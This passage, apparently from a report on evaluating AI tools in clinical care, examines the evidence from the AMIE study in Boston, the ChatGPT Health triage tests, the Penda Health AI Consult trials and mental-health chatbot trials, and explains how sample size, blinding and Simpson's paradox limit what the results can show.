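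Some people object to resilience as a target altogether, because the strain comes from the workplace. If doctors are exhausted because they have too many patients and spend their evenings on paperwork, training them to cope leaves the cause in place and implies that they are at fault. It could also backfire if employers respond to tougher staff by giving them more work. Burnout at Group Health Cooperative fell once doctors had longer visits and fewer patients, which supports this objection. The scribe trials offer some support too, because exhaustion fell after a change to the work, without any training in coping.

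The counterargument is that no redesign can remove all the strain from medicine, because patients will still die and clinicians will still have to live with their mistakes. Help aimed at the individual can also work, at least for a while. In a randomised trial that Gong and colleagues include, Baek and Cha gave some of 120 South Korean nurses an app that used AI to choose exercises for them. Over four weeks, these nurses' average score for personal burnout fell from 67.5 to 44.7 out of 100, a significantly better result than in the comparison groups. Kim, Cha and Baek (2026), in *Alleviating Nurse Burnout With an Artificial Intelligence–Selected Mobile Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Intervention*, have since tested an app that matches therapy modules to each nurse's pattern of burnout. Because these apps do not change working conditions, Baek and Cha's results weaken the claim that only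 the workplace matters, though they measured burnout and not resilience.

The objection applies more to resilience training than to measuring resilience. An evaluator can record how well clinicians recover from a bad month without blaming them for it. But AI clinical dialogue changes the work, so workload and burnout are more direct measures of its effect, and a higher resilience score should not excuse a heavier workload. Resilience matters most when clinicians come to depend on the software. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten participants after the Wisconsin trial, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if they lost the scribe. This could mean the scribe had made a hard job bearable, or that they could no longer imagine doing the job without it.

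## Safety events and the quality of clinical decisions

Clinicians can feel less exhausted and patients more satisfied even if medical decisions have not improved. Evaluators can assess the decisions more directly, within days or weeks of a conversation, by counting how often a supervisor stops or corrects the AI, recording harm to patients, and checking whether the diagnosis and plan were right. All of these except harm are process measures in Donabedian's sense, so the results depend on who judges and what reference they use.

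| Measure | Who judges | Against what | Blinded? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety stop | Physician watching the chat live | Criteria written in advance | No |
| Supervisor's correction | The same physician | The physician's own judgement | No |
| Adverse event | Whoever notices the harm, then ideally a panel | The rate of harm under usual care | Only if the panel doesn't know who used the AI |
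| Diagnostic accuracy | Physicians who read the AI's list of diagnoses | The final diagnosis in the patient's chart | Partly |
| Rating of a management plan | Physicians who read the plan | Their own judgement, often next to a doctor's plan | Yes, if they can't tell who wrote it |
| Triage accuracy | Physicians who assign each case a level of urgency | That level | Matters less, because scoring is a simple comparison |

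### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The most detailed example is a study of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research chatbot, at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from March, describes the study. *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October, according to the announcement *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Press reports of the Lancet version match the preprint on the main results but differ on how often supervisors corrected AMIE. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

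Between April and November 2025, adults with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the appointment. The clinic's triage staff had already judged that none needed emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint, and participants needed a laptop or desktop computer.

AMIE ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, with no extra medical training. It asked about the main complaint and then took a history, choosing questions to fill gaps in its working list of diagnoses. It summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct it. Finally, it suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

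Of 114 patients who started the conversation, 100 completed it. Of the other 14, seven dropped out because of protocol deviations or technical problems on their side, five because the system failed, and two because the conversation turned out to concern pregnancy or mental health. Two of the 100 then missed their appointment, so the researchers analysed 98. The study had no group of similar patients who saw the doctor without using AMIE.

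### Stops and corrections

One of seven internists watched each chat live through a shared screen, with their own camera off. They had to stop the chat if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, significant distress caused by the conversation, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. They stopped none of the 100 conversations.

The criterion of potential clinical harm leaves a lot to the supervisor's judgement, and because each chat had only one supervisor, the study could not measure whether two physicians would have agreed. Stopping a chat is also a drastic step, and the supervisors spoke to each patient straight afterwards and knew that a doctor's appointment would follow. They may therefore have let pass an error that would be dangerous for someone using a chatbot alone.

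Corrections are therefore more informative. According to the preprint, supervisors made remarks to patients three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient did not have one. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation had yet to happen.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the Lancet version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats, including one for a made-up statement. The two counts may use different definitions. For example, one may include only remarks to the patient, while the other includes anything the supervisor noted. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, refers to "frequent needed addendums", which is hard to reconcile with six in 100.

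In a study this small, the two counts are statistically similar. Three in 100 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.5 percent, and six in 100 has one of 2.2 to 12.6 percent. Under either count, errors occurred even though there were no stops. Two of the three remarks in the preprint concerned possible emergencies, and without a supervisor those patients would not have heard them until their appointments. Evaluators should define in advance what counts as a correction and have a second physician read a sample of the transcripts.

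The form of supervision also affects what evaluators can count. In the Mo trial, where doctors reviewed each message, errors per message would be a natural measure. At Penda Health, evaluators have to review the model's alerts to clinicians.

### What zero events can rule out

Suppose the true chance of a safety stop is p per conversation, and conversations are independent. The chance of seeing no stops in n conversations is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the 95 percent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

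(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also gives the upper limit for a pilot without complaints. With no stops in 100 conversations, the limit is about 3 percent (2.95 percent without the approximation), so the Boston result is compatible with 30 dangerous conversations in every 1,000.

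To show with 95% confidence that stops occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 3,000 conversations without a stop (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999). If one stop occurs, the evaluator needs about 4,700 conversations in total.

| Rate to rule out | Conversations needed if no event occurs | Conversations needed if one event occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
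| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because a fairly safe system can easily fail the test. A system with a true event rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 conversations without an event. The Boston clinic took about seven months to complete 100 conversations. At that pace, 3,000 conversations, each watched by a physician, would take more than 15 years.

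The calculation also assumes that all the conversations test the same system. After 50 encounters, the Boston team switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of long delays, expecting only a minimal loss of performance. But if the versions differ in safety, each was tested in only about 50 conversations, which gives a limit of about 6 percent for each. A developer who updates a model every few months faces the same problem.

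The limit also holds only if supervisors notice every event. If they notice only half, it doubles. The result applies only to similar patients under similar conditions. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the participants in Boston may have been less likely to argue with AMIE or confront it with claims from the internet because they knew a physician was watching. Patients with mental health problems, who might be more likely to trigger a stop, were not in the sample.

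### Adverse events

In clinical trials, an adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence in a participant, whether or not the treatment caused it. It counts as serious if it leads to death, threatens the participant's life, puts them in hospital or causes lasting disability. Unlike safety stops, adverse events include harm that appears after the conversation.

Relying on people to report safety events works badly for AI dialogue. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to wait for his appointment, and he has a heart attack that night. The hospital that treats him may never learn about the chatbot, and his clinic may never learn about the heart attack. Evaluators therefore have to contact every participant, or search their records, at a fixed time after the conversation. They have to follow up the comparison group just as thoroughly, or the group with more follow-up will seem to suffer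 more harm.

Even when evaluators find an event, they can rarely tell whether the AI caused it. A panel reviewing the man's case must guess what he would have done without the chatbot. Comparing the total number of serious events in each arm of a randomised trial avoids this guesswork but requires many patients, because the underlying illness causes most events. If 2 percent of patients under usual care have a serious event, detecting an increase to 2.5 percent would take about 13,800 patients per arm, by the same formula as for complaints.

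Brodeur and colleagues used chat terminations rather than adverse events as their main safety outcome. They did check the charts of the two patients who missed their appointments and found that neither was harmed as a result. They also reviewed every patient's chart after eight weeks, but did so to establish the diagnosis.

### Checking the diagnosis

For that review, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart, including later test results and specialists' notes, and chose the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two of them then compared that diagnosis with AMIE's list, so they were no longer blinded. They counted a match if the list contained the diagnosis itself (80 cases) or something very close (8 cases).

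AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, or 90 percent. The final diagnosis was among the first three conditions in 75 percent of cases and came first in 56 percent. A longer list can only raise the 90 percent figure, but it may also lead the doctor to order more tests.

The reference diagnosis was weaker than a chart review might suggest, because in 35 of the 98 cases it was the doctor's own impression, with no confirming test or specialist opinion. Many urgent complaints go away on their own, so nobody finds out what they were. In those 35 cases the doctor is right by definition, so the study can't reveal the doctor's mistakes.

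The doctor could also have read AMIE's suggestions before the visit. If AMIE suggested sinusitis and the doctor adopted the idea, the chart would list sinusitis and the suggestion would count as a match. This could have inflated the accuracy figure, though probably not by much, because accuracy was still high among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed. A future study could ask doctors to write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's list.

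AMIE's confidence did not predict its accuracy, and it rose during the conversation whether or not the diagnosis was right. A clinic that checked only the transcripts in which AMIE had low confidence would therefore have no reason to expect more errors in them than in the others.

### Rating the plans

After each chat, AMIE also wrote a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up. Neither patients nor their doctors saw these plans. For each case, three internists from a panel of eight compared AMIE's plan with the one the patient's doctor had recorded in the chart, and the researchers used the median rating. The table shows how many of the 98 cases got the top rating.

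| What the panel rated | AMIE | Doctors | Significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of possible diagnoses | 59 | 66 | No |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 64 | 74 | No |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 66 | 86 | Yes |
| Practicality of the plan | 73 | 91 | Yes |
| Safety of the plan | 86 | 87 | No |

When the raters compared the two plans side by side, they preferred the doctor's in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and considered them equal in 47. The doctors' advantage was clearer in the separate ratings. The gap in appropriateness would probably have been significant too without the correction for testing five questions at once. Two of AMIE's plans got an unfavourable safety rating, and none of the doctors' did. That difference could easily be chance, but 98 cases are too few to show that the plans were equally safe.

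The blinding was only partly successful. To hide who had written what, the researchers cut the longer list of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one and had Gemini rewrite every plan in the same format. The raters offered a guess about the author in 84 percent of cases and were right in 59 percent of all cases. Brodeur and colleagues considered this rate low, but about 70 percent of the guesses were correct, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The eight raters were also co-authors of the study, but they rated the doctors higher on practicality and cost, which makes it unlikely that they favoured AMIE.

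In a sample of 30 rewritten outputs from AMIE and 30 from the doctors, checkers flagged three clinically significant changes to AMIE's material and none to the doctors', so the panel may occasionally have rated something that AMIE did not write.

The doctors could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, whereas AMIE had only the chat. That may explain why AMIE considered more diagnoses and proposed less economical plans. AMIE had done better than doctors in studies where actors played the patients. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, its diagnoses were more accurate across 159 scenarios, and in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, raters judged 95 percent of its first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 72 percent for doctors. But the doctors in those studies could communicate only by text,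 which is not how they normally work.

A clinic deciding whether to adopt AMIE would want to know whether doctors make better decisions with it than without it. Comparing AMIE's plan with the doctor's does not show this, especially when the doctor has already read AMIE's notes.

### What the doctors and patients reported

The best indication of AMIE's effect on decisions comes from a survey of the doctors, who responded for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those 60, they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In the other 44, they found AMIE helpful for preparation in 33 and somewhat harmful in one. They thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57 percent of the 44 visits. The survey did not establish whether these changes were improvements.

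In interviews, ten doctors compared AMIE's notes to the work of a third-year medical student and said they could spend more of the visit verifying information than collecting it. Some found the transcripts inefficient because they arrived outside scheduled preparation time, so the doctor had to review the same patient more than once. The supervisors worried about anchoring, in which a doctor fixes on the AI's first suggestion and stops looking for alternatives. A study could test for this by checking how often doctors repeat the AI's mistakes.

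About 90 percent of patients completed each survey. Their attitudes to AI were more positive after the chat and stayed that way after the appointment. Most would be happy to use AMIE again, but fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Real patients consistently trusted it less than the actors in earlier studies did, perhaps because an actor has no private information at stake.

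Physicians and patients both rated AMIE on four aspects of the conversation, including empathy, and physicians gave higher ratings than patients on all four. Using only the physicians' ratings would have overstated how highly patients rated the conversations.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

No patient in the Boston study needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognise a real patient's emergency. Researchers who test a model on written cases can include as many emergencies as they like. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health this way soon after its launch in January 2026. *Nature Medicine* published their study in February, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a summary from their hospital system, Mount Sinai.

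*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes a study in which clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine. The team presented each case under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians independently assigned the correct level of urgency. The options were to stay at home, make a routine appointment, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department immediately.

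ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency but not at the extremes. It under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed, and over-triaged 65 percent of non-urgent cases. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that it sent patients with stroke, meningitis and severe allergic reactions to hospital, but not those with worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

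The test also varied details that should not change the advice. When friends or relatives played down the symptoms, the odds of a different recommendation in borderline cases were 11.7 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. According to the abstract as reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, crisis messages for patients with suicidal thoughts appeared more often when the patient described no specific method than when the patient did, even though a specific method suggests greater danger. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect that matters.

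A test like this can show that a model makes a certain kind of mistake, and changing one detail at a time shows what triggers it. But the 960 responses came from only 60 cases, each tested under 16 conditions. A case that the model gets wrong every time adds 16 errors, so a few difficult illnesses could account for much of the 52 percent.

The 52 percent also does not measure how often ChatGPT Health endangers its users, because that depends on how often they have emergencies. If 1 in 100 conversations concerns an emergency, and the model under-triages 52 percent of those, it gives dangerous advice in about 5 of every 1,000 conversations. At that rate, there is a 59 percent chance that a sample of 100 conversations would include no missed emergencies. A small live study can therefore find no safety events even if the system fails half of the emergencies in a written test.

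OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect normal use. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is designed for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a verdict on a single prompt. The objection is reasonable, because a follow-up question might reveal that the patient is almost too breathless to speak. However, many people leave after one reply, as most did in the *Directional AI Advice* experiment. Live conversation can also make results worse, as Bean and colleagues found with older models. So the rate of missed emergencies in real use could be higher or lower than 52 percent.

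The figure also reflects the product as it was in early 2026. OpenAI told Pulse Today that it continuously updates the model, so a later version could do much better. Researchers can easily check this by giving the same cases to each new version, though they should add new cases in case the published ones are in the training data.

Evaluators would have to start with patients who arrive at emergency departments to measure the rate of missed emergencies in live use. They could ask those patients whether they had consulted a chatbot and, with permission, read its advice. That would reveal missed emergencies among people who reached hospital, but evaluators would need death records to find those who did not.

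## Patients' health outcomes

Better decisions matter to patients if they improve health, for example by clearing up an infection or avoiding a hospital stay. An AI's effect on health is harder to measure than its effect on decisions, because most people who see a primary-care clinician recover whatever the clinician does. One large trial has tested whether an AI that advises clinicians improves patients' health, and several smaller trials have tested chatbots that talk to patients directly.

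### Which outcomes could change, and how soon

| Outcome | How evaluators collect it | When a change could appear | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symptoms of depression or anxiety | Questionnaires that patients fill in | Two to eight weeks | Patients usually know whether they had the chatbot |
| Treatment failure | Phone calls to patients, then a panel of doctors | Two weeks | Combines serious and minor events |
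| Blood pressure, blood sugar | Clinic measurements | Months | Missing for patients who don't come back |
| Emergency visits and hospital admissions | Hospital records, or patients' memory | Days to a year | A visit can be a good result |
| Death | Death registers, or calls to families | Hours to decades | Very rare in primary care |

Most trials of mental health chatbots use the same two questionnaires. On the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9), respondents rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The ratings add up to a score from 0 to 27. The Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7 (GAD-7) works the same way for seven symptoms of anxiety, with a maximum score of 21.

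Treatment failure is a suitable outcome measure for short illnesses. It usually means the patient came back with the same complaint, got worse or suffered harm from the treatment. Combining these gives a trial more events to count, but it also counts a death the same as a second visit for a sore throat.

The number of emergency visits is difficult to interpret on its own, because a chatbot may increase it by recognising heart attacks or by needlessly alarming people who have indigestion.

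The length of follow-up also has to match how soon the AI is supposed to help. A chatbot that persuades a man with chest pain to go to hospital could save his life that night. A tool that prompts a clinician to treat high blood pressure might prevent a stroke ten years later, a benefit that a two-week follow-up would miss.

### When a process measure can stand in for health

Trials that measure strokes or deaths are slow and need many patients, so evaluators would like to use process measures as proxies. This is sometimes reasonable. For example, cervical cancer takes decades to develop, but evaluators can count children vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV) instead of waiting, because research has established roughly how many cancers the vaccine prevents.

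Evaluators who measure only people's intentions can report a success even when behavior doesn't change. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues studied 1,297 parents of children who were eligible for the HPV vaccine but not known to have received it. Immediately after talking to a GPT-4o chatbot, parents were more willing to vaccinate than parents who got no message. But according to ReachMD, neither the chatbots nor government health materials increased the number of parents who reported a vaccination 15 or 45 days later, though some families may have needed longer than that to get an appointment.

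A process measure can correlate with patients' health and still be an invalid proxy for it. Suppose patients recover faster when their doctors write thorough notes. This may be because careful doctors both write thorough notes and give better care, in which case software that lengthens a careless doctor's notes won't help the patients. The AI could also affect health in ways the process measure leaves out. If it improves diagnoses but prompts so many tests that some patients are harmed, a measure of diagnostic accuracy will capture only the improvement. A measure based on notes is also unreliable if the AI helps to write them.

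Appropriate treatment is a good proxy for health where trials have shown that the treatment works and that going without it does harm, as with high blood pressure. It is a poor proxy when the patient has a cold, because patients usually recover even if the clinician prescribes the wrong treatment.

### Penda Health's first study

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as interns, provide most of the care. These clinicians get advice from Penda's tool, AI Consult, which patients never see or interact with.

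Each time a clinical officer finishes a part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour and advice. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a ringing bell icon that the officer can ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer still makes the decision. In one example, a red alert led a clinician to cancel an unnecessary antibiotic. Penda had learned from an earlier version, which gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, as they did in about 60 percent of visits.

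Penda gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. The team worked at Penda and at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, but independent physicians judged the errors by reading the visit records. The first two columns of figures in the table are published results, and the last is calculated from them.

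| Type of error | Reduction with AI | Visits needed to avoid one error | Implied share of visits with an error, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% |

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. Over the study, the share of AI-group visits in which the first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent. All clinicians who answered a survey said AI Consult improved the care they gave.

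Penda also phoned patients after their visits. In the AI group, 3.8 percent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the formula used earlier for complaints, detecting a difference this small would take about 24,400 patients per group, more than the study had.

In these results, errors were only loosely connected to short-term health. Without AI, the reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of visits, yet fewer than one patient in twenty said they were no better. Even if all of those patients had received the wrong treatment, more than 90 percent of patients with a treatment error would still have felt better. Some errors, such as leaving a chronic disease untreated, may do harm later, and Penda called patients too early to detect that.

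Errors in the history or the diagnosis harm patients mainly through the treatment that follows. If AI Consult prevents 13 percent of treatment errors, and the errors it prevents are no more dangerous than the rest, it can prevent at most about 13 percent of the failures to recover. That would lower the rate from 4.3 to 3.7 percent. The observed rate of 3.8 percent is close to this limit, so either the tool catches the more dangerous errors, as its red alerts are meant to do, or the result is partly due to chance.

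When GPT-4.1 rated the visits in place of physicians, the apparent benefit grew to 22 percent fewer treatment errors and 19 percent fewer diagnostic errors. GPT-4.1 may have detected errors that tired reviewers missed, but it may also have given better ratings to notes that a closely related model had helped to shape.

### The randomised trial at Penda

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), reports a later and more rigorous test, a cluster-randomised trial in which all patients who saw the same clinical officer were in the same arm. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers AI Consult and left 51 with the same record system without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, excluding people who needed emergency stabilisation and those who came for routine visits such as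 vaccinations. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing hospital or emergency care, and safety events ranging from an inappropriate prescription to death. Research assistants blinded to the patients' study arm phoned them on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians, also blinded, then decided whether each reported event counted as treatment failure, and a third settled disagreements.

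The definition includes some process measures, since an inappropriate prescription or a missed diagnosis can count as a failure on its own. But the physicians reviewed only events that came to light during follow-up, so they could easily have missed a wrong prescription that caused no trouble.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
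| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

An adjusted odds ratio below 1 means fewer failures with AI after allowing for other differences between the arms. Neither result was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that the AI prevented 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. They lost contact with 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm, too few to change the results unless many of those patients had poor outcomes.

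A physician panel also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI as without it, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Notes were also more comprehensive with AI. Among 826 patients, median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both arms, which is unsurprising because patients could not see the tool and did not know which arm they were in.

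### Why the raw rate and the adjusted ratio disagree

The failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted ratio favours AI, probably because patients in the two arms were spread differently across clinics. The researchers randomised clinical officers, who work at particular clinics and see very different numbers of patients. By chance, some clinics had nearly all of their patients in one arm. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

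This matters if some clinics have more failures than others, for example because they serve poorer neighbourhoods or sicker patients. The next table combines the real patient numbers from two clinics with invented failure rates, in which the AI cuts failures by a quarter at both clinics.

| Clinic | Patients without AI | Failure rate without AI | Patients with AI | Failure rate with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
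| Zimmerman | 401 | 4% | 1,088 | 3% |
| Pipeline | 585 | 1% | 90 | 0.75% |
| Both clinics together | 986 | 2.2% | 1,178 | 2.8% |

The AI reduces failures in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because most of the AI patients were at the clinic where failures are common. This is called Simpson's paradox. The trial's main analysis corrects for it with a model in which each clinic and clinical officer has a separate underlying failure rate, so the analysis mostly compares patients who went to the same clinic.

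Agweyu and colleagues also estimated the effect in each clinic separately, and 14 of the 16 estimates favoured AI. This agreement is not strong support for AI, because each clinic had only about a dozen failures and the method pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average, which tends to make them agree.

Adjusting for the clinic is sensible when the arms are this uneven, but the apparent benefit depends entirely on that adjustment, since the raw odds ratio is about 1.08. The evidence would be more convincing if the raw counts also showed an advantage.

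### Why the trial could not settle a small benefit

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 to 1 percent. They needed about 9,000 patients, allowing for clustering and loss to follow-up. The control arm's failure rate was 2.0 percent, as planned, although the researchers later wrote that failures had been rarer than expected. The problem was their assumption that AI advice would halve the failure rate.

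A fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent would be a considerable achievement for a tool that runs in the background. The same formula gives the number of patients needed to detect it:

n = 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800 per arm

The trial analysed a sample of about 4,700 per arm. Reliably detecting a fall in failures from 2.0 to 1.5 percent would take about 16,200 per arm, including the 50 percent increase that the trial's own allowance for clustering implies. If AI Consult did reduce failures by that much, the trial had only about a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

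The benefit could well be smaller than that. A 13 percent cut in failures, in line with the fall in treatment errors in Penda's first study, would lower the rate from 2.0 to 1.74 percent. Detecting that difference would require about 42,600 patients per arm before any allowance for clustering.

Deaths and hospital admissions matter more to patients, but they are rarer still. The investigators consulted two outside academics, who said a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these outcomes. The investigators decided not to extend the trial.

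The result makes it unlikely that AI Consult has a large benefit for patients. It is compatible with no benefit or with a small one, which might still be worth having across a network that sees more than 1,000 patients a day.

### From better notes to better health

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that better diagnoses and plans may eventually lead to better health, and cite Donabedian's 1966 paper for the theory. At Penda, this process could have failed at several points.

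The panel judged diagnoses and plans from the written record, and the software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into that record. Some notes may therefore have improved more than the care did, a concern Donabedian raised about judging care from records.

Prescriptions and specific diagnoses are a useful check because they depend less on how well a note reads. The trial found almost no improvement in them. Clinicians with AI were no better at using antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, though that comparison included only 315 patients. Hypertension is a stronger test because the comparison included nearly 5,600 adults, and treating it is known to prevent strokes. Clinicians newly diagnosed hypertension in 4.7 percent of patients with AI and 5.5 percent without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest a benefit.

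Clinicians also often disregarded some or all of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8 percent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6 percent of cases. The tool might help patients more if clinicians followed its advice more often, but 4.2 percent of the alerts were to some degree unsafe or inappropriate, and clinicians might then follow those too.

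Clinicians in the control arm may have provided unusually good care. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and an older system of automatic reminders had already raised adherence to guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year. Clinicians had also been able to use the earlier version of AI Consult since February 2024, so some in the control arm may have kept habits they learned from it. Both factors would shrink the difference between the arms, and a clinic with weaker care might gain more from the tool.

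Finally, many patients had little to gain, because about 60 percent had a fever or an infection, and most such illnesses are short. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, said in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may change outcomes only slightly in primary care. An evaluator could get a clearer answer by following only patients whose outcome depends heavily on treatment, for example by measuring blood pressure after six months in patients with newly discovered hypertension. The answer would apply only to those patients, not to primary care as a whole.

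The trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. A newer model might catch more errors, but illnesses such as colds would still carry little risk, and trials would still need to be large to detect an effect on patients' health.

### Chatbots that talk to patients

Trials of patient-facing chatbots have produced more varied results, and much of the variation may come from what the control group received.

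| Chatbot | Participants | Control group | Length of comparison | Difference from control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therabot | 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder | Waiting list | 8 weeks | PHQ-9 fell 3.5 points further by week 4 |
| ChatMind | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | ChatGPT, or no intervention | 3 weeks | Better PHQ-9 than with no intervention, but not than with ChatGPT |
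| Rosie | 400 pregnant people and new parents | Children's book club | 12 months | None in depression or anxiety |
| Dialysis chatbot | 45 dialysis patients | General chatbot, or standard care | 4 weeks | Fewer unmet information needs than with the general chatbot; no significant difference from standard care |

The best-known result comes from a trial of Therabot, a language model that a team at Dartmouth College trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They gave Therabot to 106 people, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks and optional use for another four. The other 104 went on a waiting list and, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), got the chatbot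 after eight weeks.

The average PHQ-9 score had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list after four weeks, and by 7.93 and 4.22 after eight weeks. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved significantly more with Therabot. According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a fall of 5 points or more on the PHQ-9 is clinically meaningful for a patient.

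Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), led with a 51 percent average reduction in symptoms among people with depression. That figure is the change within the Therabot group, and Therabot did not cause all of it. By week eight, symptom scores had fallen by 7.93 points in the Therabot group and 4.22 points among people on the waiting list. Many participants probably joined during a bad period and would have felt better anyway. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the groups, which was 3.50 points at four weeks and 3.71 at eight.

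Even this difference may overstate Therabot's effect, because the control group was only a waiting list. As in the scribe trials, participants knew which group they were in, which could affect their answers. People on the waiting list may also have put off looking for other help because they had been promised the chatbot. The trial can't separate the effect of what Therabot said from the benefit to users of doing something about their problem every day.

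Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compared the results to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. But nobody in the trial was assigned to a therapist, so the comparison is with patients in other studies, who may have been more or less ill. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control group and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy. The results also apply to a supervised chatbot. Staff read Therabot's messages after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

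**ChatMind.** The choice of control group can greatly affect how effective a chatbot appears. In a small pilot, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned participants to ChatMind, an app that provides structured therapy sessions, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to no intervention. The ChatGPT group had the same number of conversations as the ChatMind group, about whatever was bothering them. Compared with no intervention, PHQ-9 scores improved by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and by 0.44 with ChatGPT. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure.

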